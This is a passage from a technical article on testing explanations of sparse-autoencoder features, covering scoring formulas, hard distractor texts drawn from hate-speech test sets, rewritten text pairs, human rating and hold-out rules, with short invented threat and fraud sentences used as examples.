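Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, measured how well different scoring formulas detect explanations that are too broad or too narrow. For each unit, such as a neuron, they started with a list of the inputs to which the correct explanation applies. In the Extra Labels Test, they doubled the list by adding random inputs, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. In the Missing Labels Test, they removed a random half of the list, which imitates one that is too narrow. A formula passes a test if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units. They also checked whether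 each formula gives correct explanations higher scores than incorrect ones, using neurons whose function is already known.

The table shows results for six formulas, averaged over vision and language models. The first two columns of figures give the share of units whose score fell.

| Formula | Too narrow | Too broad | Ranking of correct explanations (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
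| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top-and-random texts | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Correlation, uniformly sampled texts | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |

Balanced accuracy and AUROC, the usual formulas for detection, reliably detect explanations that are too narrow but often miss ones that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced random additions with real broader categories.

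A short calculation explains the failure. If a unit fires on a share $p$ of all inputs, doubling the list adds false alarms on a share $p/(1-p)$ of the non-activating inputs. Balanced accuracy therefore falls from 1 by

$$\frac{p}{2(1-p)}.$$

This is less than 0.001 for any unit that fires on fewer than about one input in 500. For a feature that fires on one text in 10,000, the fall is 0.00005. The F1 score combines precision and recall as

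$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Doubling the list halves the precision and leaves the recall at 1, so the F1 score drops from 1 to 0.67 no matter how rarely the unit fires.

Switching to the F1 score would not fix a detection test, though, because precision depends on the mix of texts. A test with 100 activating texts and 100 random ones makes the feature look thousands of times more common than it is. If none of the random texts contains "stop", the broad explanation also gets an F1 score of 1. The correlation results depend on the mix too, since the same formula passes with uniformly sampled texts and fails with top-and-random ones.

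Keeping the natural mix is possible but costly. For a feature that fires on one text in 10,000, a researcher would need about a million texts to get 100 activating ones. Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection with Llama 70B cost about 0.6 cents per feature for 100 texts, so testing each explanation on a million texts would cost around $59. Finding the informative non-activating texts and testing those is cheaper.

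Paulo and colleagues write that detection measures both precision and recall because it includes non-activating texts, while an earlier account of the pipeline from the same research group, EleutherAI, called random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision". Both descriptions are accurate. Random texts catch an explanation that covers much of ordinary text, such as "prepositions and articles", but they often miss one that is 20 times too broad and still matches little text.

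EleutherAI also had a language model read each of 300 explanations and write ten texts that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the texts did not activate it. EleutherAI suggested that the writing model might have been too weak, or that the explanations left out context the feature needs. For example, an explanation might mention "stop" but leave out the "don't" that must come before it.

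*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses an easier version. A language model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the explanation passes if the average activation is higher on the first five. For a feature that fires on threats, both the tone label and the content label would probably pass, because a model asked to write hostile texts is likely to include some threats, and so is a model asked to write about violence. Oikarinen and colleagues add that tests based on generated texts favour explanations that are too narrow, because the texts cover only some of the cases an explanation describes.

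### Sentences that resemble the activating ones

Instead of random texts, a test can use non-activating texts that resemble the activating ones. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, introduced a method that uses similarity to find these "close negative sentences". For the "don't stop" feature, a close negative might be "The bus will stop here", which counts against the broad explanation.

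The researchers developed the method because automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to fail to account for features with several meanings. They report that it falsifies explanations more effectively and exposes biases in existing methods. They also introduced a format that divides an explanation into components and a procedure that refines it step by step along a branching tree of versions. Both improved the explanations.

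Close negatives are good at showing that an explanation is too broad, but they may not help to choose between two explanations. The maximum gap between two explanations' scores depends only on how often they disagree, and a text can be difficult for both without making them disagree. The next table keeps the 50 activating texts from the invented example and changes the 50 non-activating ones.

| The 50 non-activating texts | Tone label | Content label | Gap | Limit |
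|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random: 49 neutral and harmless, 1 harsh and harmless | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Similar: 50 other threats | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Mixed: 50 scathing film reviews | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

With 50 other threats, both scores fall below chance, which means the feature responds to something narrower than either label describes. But the scorer accepts every threat under both labels, so the labels remain nearly tied, and the limit is even lower than it was for random texts. The film reviews separate the labels clearly, although a researcher who picks only reviews on which the feature stays at zero guarantees that the tone label will fail on all of them.

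A search for texts similar to a threat is likely to return other threats rather than reviews. For "Mention this to anyone, you pathetic worm, and I will break your legs", the closest matches in a large collection would be sentences such as "Breathe a word of this, you miserable rat, and I'll smash your knees", which is similar in subject, wording, tone and harm. A scathing film review shares only the threat's contempt, and the polite note about Mrs Hale's savings shares only its harmful aim, so both would rank much lower.

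Some close sentences would differ in tone. A court report might read, "The defendant told the witness that he would break her legs if she spoke." This is still about a threat, but the wording is calm, so the feature should stay silent if the tone label is right and fire if the content label is right. A search by topic may therefore find counterexamples to the content label more easily than to the tone label, since a harsh text about a harmless subject is on a different topic from a threat. If so, the tone label would pass the test more often than it should. This is a prediction based on how such a search works, and sorting the close negatives into the four kinds of text would be an easy way to check it.

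A researcher can also ask a language model to write counterexamples, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did in their study of reasoning features.

### Texts on which a neighbouring feature fires

The SAE itself can supply difficult texts. Each feature has a decoder direction, a fixed list of numbers that the SAE's decoder scales and adds to its reconstruction of the activations whenever the feature fires. Features with similar decoder directions often respond to related things. One reason is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE has several specific features where a smaller one has a single general feature. An explanation that fits the general feature is likely to be too broad for each specific one.

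EleutherAI used harder test texts in a method it called "neighbors". To test an explanation of one feature, the method finds other features with similar decoder directions and takes counterexamples from the texts on which they fire. EleutherAI put the results in an appendix because the method did not fully account for features that fire together. A neighbour's text is not a counterexample if it also activates the feature under test.

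*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a larger comparison that avoids this problem by using only distractors on which the tested feature is inactive. The scorer had to distinguish each feature's activating examples from random inactive texts in one test, and from up to 50 inactive texts on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fired in the other. The table gives the AUROC averaged over eight models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 9B, with 100 randomly chosen features per model.

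| Explainer and scorer | Random texts | Neighbours' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen explains, Mistral scores | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral explains, Qwen scores | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the harder texts removed 30% to 39% of the explanations' advantage over chance. Scores fell for all eight models and with both explainer-scorer pairs.

The harder texts also changed how the models compared. When Qwen wrote the explanations and the test texts were random, Gemma 2 9B's features scored highest of the eight models, at 0.83, and GPT-2's were near the bottom, at 0.75. With neighbours' texts, both scored 0.68, so much of Gemma's apparent lead came from texts that were easy to reject.

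Using neighbours' texts also changed a comparison between two types of SAE. The paper's main proposal is a modified SAE, trained after removing the single direction that accounts for most of the variation in a model's activations. For the 100 features with the largest effect on Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral writing the explanations, the modified SAE scored 0.70 on random texts and the standard one scored 0.59. On neighbours' texts, both scored about 0.62. The modified SAE also lost its lead on GPT-2, going from 0.05 ahead to 0.01 behind. But when Qwen wrote the explanations and Mistral scored them, the modified SAE kept a clear lead on both kinds of text. The random test alone would not have shown that the result depends on the choice of explainer and scorer.

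These scores are probably lower partly because some explanations are too broad, but the scorer may also struggle with fine distinctions that a good explanation makes. The design of the SAEs may contribute too. They allow at most 64 features to fire on each token, so a feature can be at zero because 64 others had higher values. If a feature narrowly missed the top 64 on a neighbour's text, that text could still fit the explanation well, and the explanation would lose credit for a small difference in ranking.

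Whether a tone label and a content label tie depends on the feature's neighbours. Suppose a feature for violent threats has a neighbour that fires on blackmail. The neighbour's texts are harsh and harmful, so the labels stay tied, as they did with the 50 other threats. If the neighbour fires on insulting reviews instead, its texts are harsh but harmless, and the labels get different scores. The researcher does not control which of these neighbours the SAE has learned.

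### Scoring an explanation on the difference between two features

Neighbours also matter because a single explanation may fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studied 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M with short annotations by human experts. The experts used only 235 different annotations, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The most common annotation, "plural nouns", was used for 101 features.

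McCann also measured how much an annotation narrows the choice of feature. Picking one feature from 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information. The annotations supplied 6.65 bits on average, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

The 82.1% figure may be unusually high because the collection covers a narrow range of topics. Most of the common annotations concern grammatical number, such as "singular subjects" and "promotes plural verbs". Some of the sharing is also harmless. Of the 106 annotations that appeared more than once, 60 occurred in more than one layer, and a model may well represent plural nouns in several layers. McCann expects machine-written explanations to overlap even more but did not measure this.

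The experts' notes included details that the short annotations left out. Different features labelled "plural nouns" had notes such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages". Similarly, "hostile wording" could accurately but incompletely describe one feature that fires on threats, another that fires on reviews and a third that fires on quarrels between drivers.

Ordinary detection cannot reveal this. McCann proves that two features with the same explanation must get the same detection score if they fire on the same test texts. The tie between a tone label and a content label is similar, but it involves two explanations for one feature. In both cases, the test lacks texts that would reveal the difference.

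McCann's proposed remedy is discrimination scoring, which tests whether an explanation helps a scorer tell a feature from its closest neighbours. It has four steps:

1. For a feature $f$, find the $k$ other features whose firing overlaps with it most. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of texts on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does.
2. For each neighbour $g$, collect pairs of texts. In each pair, $f$ fires on the first text, $x^{+}$, but $g$ does not, and $g$ fires on the second, $x^{-}$, but $f$ does not.
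3. Give the scorer the explanation of $f$ and have it estimate, for each text separately, the probability that $f$ fires.
4. Count how often the estimate is higher for $x^{+}$ than for $x^{-}$, and average the result over the neighbours.

With $J(x,E)$ for the scorer's estimate on text $x$ given explanation $E$, and $D(f)$ for the set of neighbours, the score is

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f,E) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g\in D(f)} \Pr\big[\,J(x^{+},E) > J(x^{-},E)\,\big].$$

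An explanation that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5, even if it does well in ordinary detection. McCann gives an example with eight neighbours and four pairs of texts per neighbour, and estimates that this would cost about 32 times as much as a detection score.

McCann proposed the score and gave pseudocode for it but did not run it with a language-model judge. No results yet show how explanations perform on it or how much the scores depend on how neighbours are chosen. McCann expects rankings to be fairly stable across selection methods but has not tested this.

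McCann also suggests dividing an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. This would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101. The method needs no further calls to a language model, but it counts only exact matches, so rewording "hostile wording" as "wording that is hostile" would remove the penalty without making the explanation any more specific.

Discrimination scoring could separate tone from content in the following invented case. Suppose that $f$ fires on threats, and that a neighbour $g$ fires on scathing reviews and on some of the same threats. In a typical pair, $x^{+}$ is a threat that activates only $f$, and $x^{-}$ is a review that activates only $g$. Both texts are hostile, so the tone label gives the scorer no basis for rating the threat higher, and the score for this neighbour is about 0.5. With the content label, the scorer should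 rate the threat higher almost every time, for a score close to 1.

Pairs like this may exist in real SAEs. Wang and colleagues' list of GPT-4o features, for example, has separate entries for "scathing review" and "toxic persona". But the program chooses neighbours by how often features fire on the same texts, and a feature for threats may overlap most with features for blackmail, bullying and villains' speeches. A violent threat and a blackmail letter are both hostile and harmful, so each label would score about 0.5 on that pair of texts. To compare the two labels, a researcher needs texts that match the activating examples in tone or harm, but not both.

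## Choosing and checking the distractor texts

To separate a tone label from a content label, a researcher has to seek out texts such as savage reviews and polite frauds instead of leaving them to chance. The steps, in order, are:

1. Write down the rival explanations.
2. List kinds of text for which they make opposite predictions.
3. Collect or write texts of each kind.
4. Have people rate the tone and the harm of each text separately.
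5. Discard texts that the raters find unclear.
6. Fix the set, by saving the texts, the ratings and each label's predictions.
7. Run the model and record where the feature fires.

The researcher should make the many judgements in the first six steps before knowing which label the feature's behaviour supports. No published study appears to have followed the whole procedure for a tone label and a content label. But people who build test sets for hate-speech detectors already know most of the steps, because those detectors also mistake rude text for harmful text. Some of the texts in those test sets can be reused.

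### Turning the explanations into a list of texts

Each explanation has to be specific enough to predict whether the feature will fire on each kind of text on the list. The content label "violence, fraud and other serious harm to people" does not specify whether a demeaning stereotype counts as serious harm. If the researcher decides this only after seeing that the feature fires on stereotypes, the label can be interpreted to fit the result, so the test cannot count against it.

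*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a collection of short English texts for testing hate-speech detectors, shows one way to draw up a list. A review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate produced 59 candidate tests. HateCheck includes 29 of them, of which 18 cover kinds of hateful text and 11 cover non-hateful text that shares words or phrasing with the hateful kinds. It leaves out any test for which the correct answer was in dispute, including tests of humour, because whether a joke is hateful depends on the reader's values.

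For the invented feature that fires on threats and villains' speeches, a list might look like this.

| Kind of text | Tone label | Content label | Intent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scathing film review | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Insults between friends | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Polite plan for a fraud | Does not fire | Fires | Fires |
| Calm statement of a plan to injure someone | Does not fire | Fires | Fires |
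| Warning on a bottle of drain cleaner | Does not fire | Fires | Does not fire |
| News report of a fatal factory fire | Does not fire | Fires | Does not fire |
| Calm review of the same film | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire |

The calm review controls for topic. If the feature fires on it, the feature may be responding to films, so its firing on the scathing review is no evidence for the tone label.

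The warning and the news report separate the content label from the intent label, as long as nobody in them intends harm. A report of a robbery is unsuitable because the robber intends harm. Reports of accidents, epidemics and floods are suitable because they describe serious harm that nobody intended.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) supplies further controls. It tests whether chatbots refuse harmless requests, using 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, 25 of each of ten types. Some of the questions use an alarming word in a harmless sense, such as killing weeds in a garden. A feature that fires on those responds to vocabulary, which is an alternative explanation to all three labels. Other questions ask for the definition of armed robbery or about events such as the Trail of Tears. The person asking doesn't want to hurt anyone, so these questions can test a narrower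 intent label that covers only the writer's own aims.

HateCheck's 314 examples of counter-speech, in which someone objects to hateful remarks, can serve the same purpose. In 173 of them, the writer quotes the remark, so the text contains hostile words even though its aim is benign. Raters have to judge the tone of these texts from scratch.

### Harsh texts that do no harm

Scathing reviews are plentiful. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a study of reward models, uses film reviews from IMDB. One reviewer says the acting was so poor that the cast's instructors might have broken in to apologise. The review is plainly contemptuous, but nobody in it is in danger. Most reviews are long and only scathing in parts, so the researcher should cut out the excerpt first and have people rate that. A rating of the whole review may not hold for a 32-token excerpt.

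HateCheck contains 100 examples of harmless profanity, 65 of abuse aimed at objects such as cauliflower, and 81 of reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use about themselves. Some of its "non-hateful" texts are still harmful, such as "I will hurt you" and "Death to all capitalists", because Röttger and his co-authors define hate speech as abuse of a protected group or its members. If a researcher imported every non-hateful text as harsh-harmless, a correct content label would lose points on threats like these.

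Profanity is also different from hostility. One HateCheck example is a mild outburst by someone who has forgotten their keys, which a rater could reasonably call coarse but not hostile, contemptuous or scathing. A feature that doesn't activate on such texts could still fit the tone label.

Whether a slur is reclaimed depends heavily on who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes IYKYK, a corpus of 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community annotated each post, and the question about reclamation asked them to suppose that the author belonged to the group. A language model given only the post lacks that information, so the usable posts are those whose wording shows that the speaker is a member and on which the annotators largely agree. The corpus keeps every annotator's answer, so a researcher can select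 for agreement. Even then, a language model acting as scorer may misread the posts. Fewer examples are available outside English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalents.

None of these collections has a category for friendly insults, so the researcher will probably have to write them. The text has to show that the two people are friends, as in "Happy birthday, you ugly old fraud. Usual table at seven, and I'm paying." Without the second sentence, raters could take the first as abuse.

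### Harmful texts in calm wording

Implicit hate speech is the largest ready-made source of neutral-harmful text. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) built the Implicit Hate Corpus from the Twitter accounts of US hate groups. They collected about 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017 and kept those with words typical of each group's ideology. They then removed tweets that a classifier flagged as offensive or that contained a term from two lists of swearwords and slurs. Three crowd workers labelled each tweet in the sample as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hateful, which yielded 4,909 implicit hate tweets.

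A text without swearwords is not always calm. ElSherief and colleagues classed 24% of their enlarged set of 6,346 implicit tweets as white grievance and 13% as irony, and tweets of both kinds can be bitter. Some of the ironic tweets also hide the harm too well. In one, the writer pretends to be horrified that Disney might have to hire Americans, and only a reader who knows which group posted it would clearly see the prejudice. If the harm is not in the text, a feature's failure to activate gives no evidence about whether the content label is right. The corpus includes a written statement of what each implicit tweet implies, which a researcher can use to check whether an ordinary reader would reach the same meaning from the tweet alone.

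For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them meant to be toxic. They gave the model example sentences to imitate, taken from hate forums and Reddit for the toxic half and from blogs and news articles for much of the benign half. They checked the statements against a word list, and 98.2% contained no profanity or slurs. When people rated a sample, they judged only 67.7% of the statements from toxic prompts to be toxic. The share fell to 40.3% when the statements were generated with a method that steers the wording to fool a toxicity classifier.

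Suppose a researcher assumed these statements matched their prompts and used 100 of them as neutral-harmful texts. A feature that responded perfectly to harm would fire on only about 68, and the content label would appear wrong for the other 32.

Both collections concern prejudice, which is only a small part of what the content label covers. XSTest adds some breadth with 200 unsafe questions, made by minimally editing the safe ones. For instance, a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) becomes one about killing a person. Both versions are worded matter-of-factly, but only the edited one is harmful. Since these are all single-sentence questions, a feature that responds to statements or stories might not respond to them.

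The researcher will probably have to write the examples of polite fraud and calm plans to hurt someone. These texts should name an aim, a victim and a consequence, and leave out anything that would help a reader carry out the plan, such as substances, quantities, security weaknesses or real names. "I have decided to poison my brother on Sunday. Thank you for being so patient with me this year" is calm and clearly harmful, but gives no method. A feature that fires only on technical instructions would not fire on such texts, so if a feature does not fire, the researcher can conclude only that it does not respond to plainly stated harmful aims.

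### Natural texts and rewritten pairs

Natural texts show how a feature behaves on what people actually write, but they differ in many ways at once. If every harsh-harmless text is a film review and every neutral-harmful text is about money, a feature for films will look like a feature for tone.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how badly this can mislead in *Style or Content?* by training a classifier to tell two English translations of the Bible apart by style. When the training data used different passages for each translation, the classifier was 94.9% accurate on test data that was also split this way, but only 55.3% accurate, little better than guessing, when both translations covered the same passages. It had learned which passages went with which translation. A classifier trained on shared passages scored about 87% on both kinds of test. An ordinary held-out test would not have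 revealed the problem, because it would have contained the same link between passage and translation.

Liu and colleagues measure the overlap as

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}.$$

For a distractor set, $S$ can be the tone of a text and $C$ its topic. $H(S)$ is then the information needed to specify the tone, and $I(C;S)$ is how much of that information the topic provides. The value of $\alpha$ is 0 if no topic appears in both tones and 1 if every topic appears equally often in both.

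An invented set has ten topics for the harsh texts and ten for the neutral texts, with two texts per topic in each tone. If five topics appear in both tones, the topic reveals the tone for half of the 40 texts, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. The measure treats topics as either identical or different, so a set of harsh film reviews and neutral theatre reviews would have an $\alpha$ of 0, although the topics are close.

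Harmful and harmless texts cannot match completely because harm depends partly on content. They can still share a setting, as in these invented examples about one person's savings.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh | "Your savings plan is idiotic, Mrs Hale. A child could do better by spring." | "That gullible old fool Mrs Hale trusts me. We'll bleed her dry by spring." |
| Neutral | "Your savings plan could do better, Mrs Hale. Shall we review it in spring?" | "Mrs Hale trusts me completely, so her savings should be ours by spring." |

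A language model can produce such sets by rewriting one text in another tone. This keeps the topic and length nearly fixed, but it may change the harm. Suppose the original is "Mention this to anyone, you pathetic worm, and I will break your legs." A good calm version is "Please keep this between us. If you mention it to anyone, I will break your legs." A poor one is "Please keep this between us, as there could be consequences", which removes most of the threat along with the insult. If the feature does not activate on the poor version, the tone label scores better, even though the feature may be responding to the threat rather than the tone.

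Rewriting has other side effects. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors, whatever else it has to change. A comparison between an original and its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of tone with the effect of tidier text. Their remedy is to rewrite twice and compare the two rewrites. They developed it for reward models, but it carries over to a feature. If $a(y)$ is the feature's value on text $y$, and $R_{\text{calm}}$ and $R_{\text{harsh}}$ are the two kinds of rewriting, the effect of tone on a harsh original is

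$$\delta(y) = a\big(R_{\text{harsh}}(R_{\text{calm}}(y))\big) - a\big(R_{\text{calm}}(y)\big).$$

Both texts in the comparison have been through the language model, so corrected typing errors cancel out.

The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the measured value. Either assumption could fail here. A model may add a threat when it makes a text harsher, but not when it makes a text calmer. An SAE feature is also zero below a threshold, so a small side effect can matter a lot for a text near the threshold and not at all for others. Double rewriting reduces the problem, but people still need to read the results.

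Writing new texts to order has similar risks. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a test set by having one model answer the same questions in different tones, then looked for the SAE features that differed most between the tones. For an "organized" tone, the label of one top feature described transitions between questions and answers in educational material. This suggests that asking for a tone also changed the layout of the answers.

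A set with both natural texts and rewritten pairs is the safest choice. If the feature fires on natural scathing reviews but not on calm texts that a model has made harsh, the rewrites may be flawed, or the feature may depend on something else that reviews share.

### Having people check the texts

Karne's study of explanations across languages is a good model for checking rewrites because it depended on sentences keeping their meaning when their wording changed. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded 300 English sentences and translated the results into Russian and Serbian. Its instructions were to stay within 30% of the original length and to preserve the strength of every claim, so that "may" did not become "will". The instruction about strength would also help keep a threat from becoming a hint.

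Karne then filtered the results with LaBSE, a model that represents sentences as lists of numbers so a program can compare their meanings. A rewording passed if its cosine similarity was at least 0.80. In English, 97 of the 300 sentences needed more than one attempt.

Two native speakers of each language checked pairs that had passed. Each speaker judged 200 pairs, including 100 that both judged, and answered two yes-or-no questions about each pair: does the new sentence keep the meaning, and does it read naturally? A reversed negation or a changed number counted as a change of meaning, but a difference in style did not. If either answer was no, the speaker supplied a correction.

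| | English | Russian | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 96.0% | 90.7% | 70.7% |
| Corrected for meaning only | 11 | 0 | 57 |
| Corrected for naturalness only | 1 | 18 | 14 |
| Corrected for both | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| Validators agreed on whether to accept | 100% | 89% | 77% |

Every corrected sentence had already passed the similarity filter. In Serbian, a validator considered the meaning of 74 of the 300 wrong. Such a filter can remove failed rewrites quickly, but it can't replace a human reader. It may be even less suitable for changes of tone, because a faithful calm version can share few words with the original, while "I will break your legs" and "I won't break your legs" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. The researcher should choose the cutoff by testing it on a few pairs that people have already judged.

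Karne also chose a rule for settling disagreements in advance, so nobody could pick the version that gave a more favorable result. When the two validators corrected a sentence differently, Karne used one validator's version if the sentence's number in the source collection was odd and the other's if it was even.

Besides meaning and naturalness, raters need to judge how hostile a distractor's wording is, how harmful its content is and, if one of the rival labels is about intent, whether anyone in the text means harm. It is sensible to have different people rate tone and harm, because someone who has just rated a text as hostile may also rate it as more harmful. The raters should not know which kind of text the writer was trying to produce.

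Hartvigsen and colleagues asked about harm and intent separately, because a biased statement can be well meant. They used a five-point scale for harm and counted the middle point as ambiguous. All three raters agreed in 55% of cases on whether a statement was toxic, harmless or ambiguous, and at least two agreed in 93%.

Intent is especially hard to rate. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people write one sentence on what a prompt's writer wanted, then rate the prompt's harm on a four-point scale with two "uncertain" options. When the scale was merged into safe and harmful, the raters agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The new labels matched those in the source dataset for only 72% of the prompts. Ferrao and colleagues had picked prompts that confused a classifier, so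 ordinary texts should be easier to rate. Even so, a dataset's existing labels can't replace new ratings.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when almost every text passes. Karne's Russian validators agreed on 89% of the sentences but had a kappa of only 0.21, because there were so few rejections that chance alone would have produced high agreement. Karne therefore relied on the raw percentage and on Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable when most answers are the same and came to 0.87.

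Models can do some of the early sorting. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) uses language models to write HateCheck-style tests, then uses another model to check each text against stated hypotheses, such as "That text contains obscene language." But the checking model may confuse harsh wording with harm, the mistake the distractors are meant to expose, so people should make the final ratings.

To remove unclear texts from HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators judge each of the 3,901 candidates and discarded the 22 on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. Most of the texts came from templates, such as a sentence with a gap for the name of a group, and the team also discarded every text that shared a template with one of those 22. This raised the total to 173 and prevented some groups from having fewer examples than others. Rewritten sets need a similar rule. If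 the raters reject one version of the text about Mrs Hale's savings, the other three should be discarded too.

Discarding unclear texts makes the test less ambiguous but narrows the range of texts it covers. If raters reject many of the calm harmful texts and few of the reviews, the remaining harmful texts will be the blatant ones. Publishing the number of rejections for each kind of text lets readers judge how widely the result applies.

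### Why the feature must not choose the texts

Keeping only the distractors on which the feature doesn't fire ruins the comparison. Suppose we need hard non-activating examples for detection, so we write 100 scathing reviews, run the model and keep those on which the feature stays at zero. If the feature fires on 90 of the 100, the tone label, which predicts firing on all of them, is right 90% of the time. On the ten reviews we keep, it is right 0% of the time. It would also score 0% if the feature fired on 99 reviews, or on one, so the score doesn't measure how well the label fits reviews.

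Milder selection causes milder errors. Let $q$ be the share of harsh-harmless texts on which the feature fires. If the researcher keeps a share $r_1$ of the texts on which it fires and a share $r_0$ of the silent ones, the tone label's accuracy on the texts that remain is

$$\frac{q\,r_1}{q\,r_1+(1-q)\,r_0}.$$

This equals $q$ only when $r_1 = r_0$ (or when $q$ is 0 or 1). With $q = 0.9$, a researcher who looks at the results and drops half of the silent reviews as "not really scathing" raises the accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95. Each decision to drop a review might be defensible on its own, but the result is biased because the researcher examined only the reviews that contradict the label.

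Texts should therefore enter or leave the set based on their content. If someone finds a fault after the run, such as a batch of garbled excerpts, they have to check every text for the same fault, whether or not the feature fired on that text.

Selecting texts by activation is legitimate for showing that counterexamples exist. In their study of reasoning features, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write texts that contained no reasoning but might still activate a feature. A text counted only if the feature reached at least half of its highest value on the original reasoning samples. Gemini also reworded the reasoning samples, and a reworded sample counted only if the feature stayed below a twentieth of that highest value. The search ran for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three successes of each type. None of the 248 features examined this way met the team's definition of a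 genuine reasoning feature.

Such a search can refute a claim that a feature fires on all reasoning and nothing else, but it does not measure how often the feature departs from that rule. If a feature fires on one in 20 texts of some kind, a search through 100 of them has an 88% chance of finding at least three that activate it. Similarly, three scathing reviews that activate a feature would be weak support for a tone label if the researcher had to try 100 to find them.

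### What to hold out

The hold-out rule also applies to non-activating texts. Jiang and colleagues describe an explainer that receives ten activating and ten non-activating phrases for each feature. If the non-activating phrases include a scathing review, the explainer already has evidence that the tone label fails on that review. Many researchers reuse published explanations without knowing which texts the explainer received. They can avoid overlap by generating new explanations from known texts or by writing the distractors themselves.

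Near-duplicates should be removed along with exact copies. For ToxiGen's human-rated test set, Hartvigsen and colleagues chose statements whose cosine similarity to every training statement was at most 0.7. The same text can also appear in more than one dataset. Of IYKYK's 300 posts, 141 come from the DynaHate dataset and two from ToxiGen, and the Implicit Hate Corpus includes tweets and posts from two older datasets. A researcher who combines several sources should search for duplicates across all of them.

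When the texts are split into two halves, those from the same template have to go in the same half. HateCheck's 460 templates produced an average of 7.6 texts each. If a researcher split the texts at random, a template with seven texts would have only a 1 in 64 chance of falling entirely in one half. Nearly every template would appear in both, so an explanation revised on one half would be tested on the same sentences in the other, with only the group's name changed. A text and its rewrites also have to go in the same half.

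The topics used to revise explanations also need to be separate from those in the final test, because people revise explanations after seeing how they fail. Suppose a researcher finds that the feature fires on scathing film reviews and changes the explanation from "threatening wording" to "hostile or scathing wording". More film reviews would only test whether the new explanation fits the kind of text that prompted it, so the researcher needs another topic, such as restaurant reviews, to test whether it describes scathing wording in general. The researcher could use film reviews, insults between teammates and investment fraud to revise explanations, and keep restaurant reviews, insults between siblings and inheritance fraud for the final test. If the final test leads to another revision, the new explanation needs to be tested on new topics.

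## Measuring which kinds of text make the feature fire

Once the texts are fixed, the researcher runs the model on all of them and measures the feature's firing rate for each of the four kinds, meaning the share of texts of that kind on which the feature fires. This rate depends only on the model, the SAE, the texts and a few settings, whereas a detection score also depends on how the scorer interprets the explanation. If the tone label scores badly on film reviews, the feature may not fire on them, or the scorer may not classify them as hostile. By measuring the firing rate first, the researcher learns what a good explanation would have to predict.

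### The effect of tone and the effect of harm

Suppose that the feature has these firing rates on 100 held-out texts of each kind. (All firing rates for this feature are invented.)

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The effect of tone is the rise in the firing rate from neutral to harsh wording, averaged over harmful and harmless texts:

$$\frac{(0.95-0.10)+(0.90-0.02)}{2} = 0.865.$$

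The effect of harm is the rise from harmless to harmful content, averaged over harsh and neutral texts:

$$\frac{(0.95-0.90)+(0.10-0.02)}{2} = 0.065.$$

The interaction measures whether harm matters more in harsh texts than in neutral ones:

$$(0.95-0.90)-(0.10-0.02) = -0.03.$$

This feature responds almost entirely to tone. With 100 independent texts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.025 for each effect and 0.05 for the interaction. The effect of harm is therefore small but probably real, while the interaction could easily be zero. If the texts come in rewritten sets, such as the four about Mrs Hale's savings, they are not independent, so the researcher should estimate the error by resampling whole sets.

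Running the feature on only the two kinds of distractor would be quicker but could mislead. Neither a feature that needs both harshness and harm nor a feature for cooking would fire on scathing reviews or politely worded fraud. The harsh-harmful texts distinguish the two, because only the first feature should fire on them. The neutral-harmless texts show how often the feature fires for unrelated reasons.

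The next table compares four possible features.

| Feature | Harsh, harmful | Harsh, harmless | Neutral, harmful | Neutral, harmless | Tone effect | Harm effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
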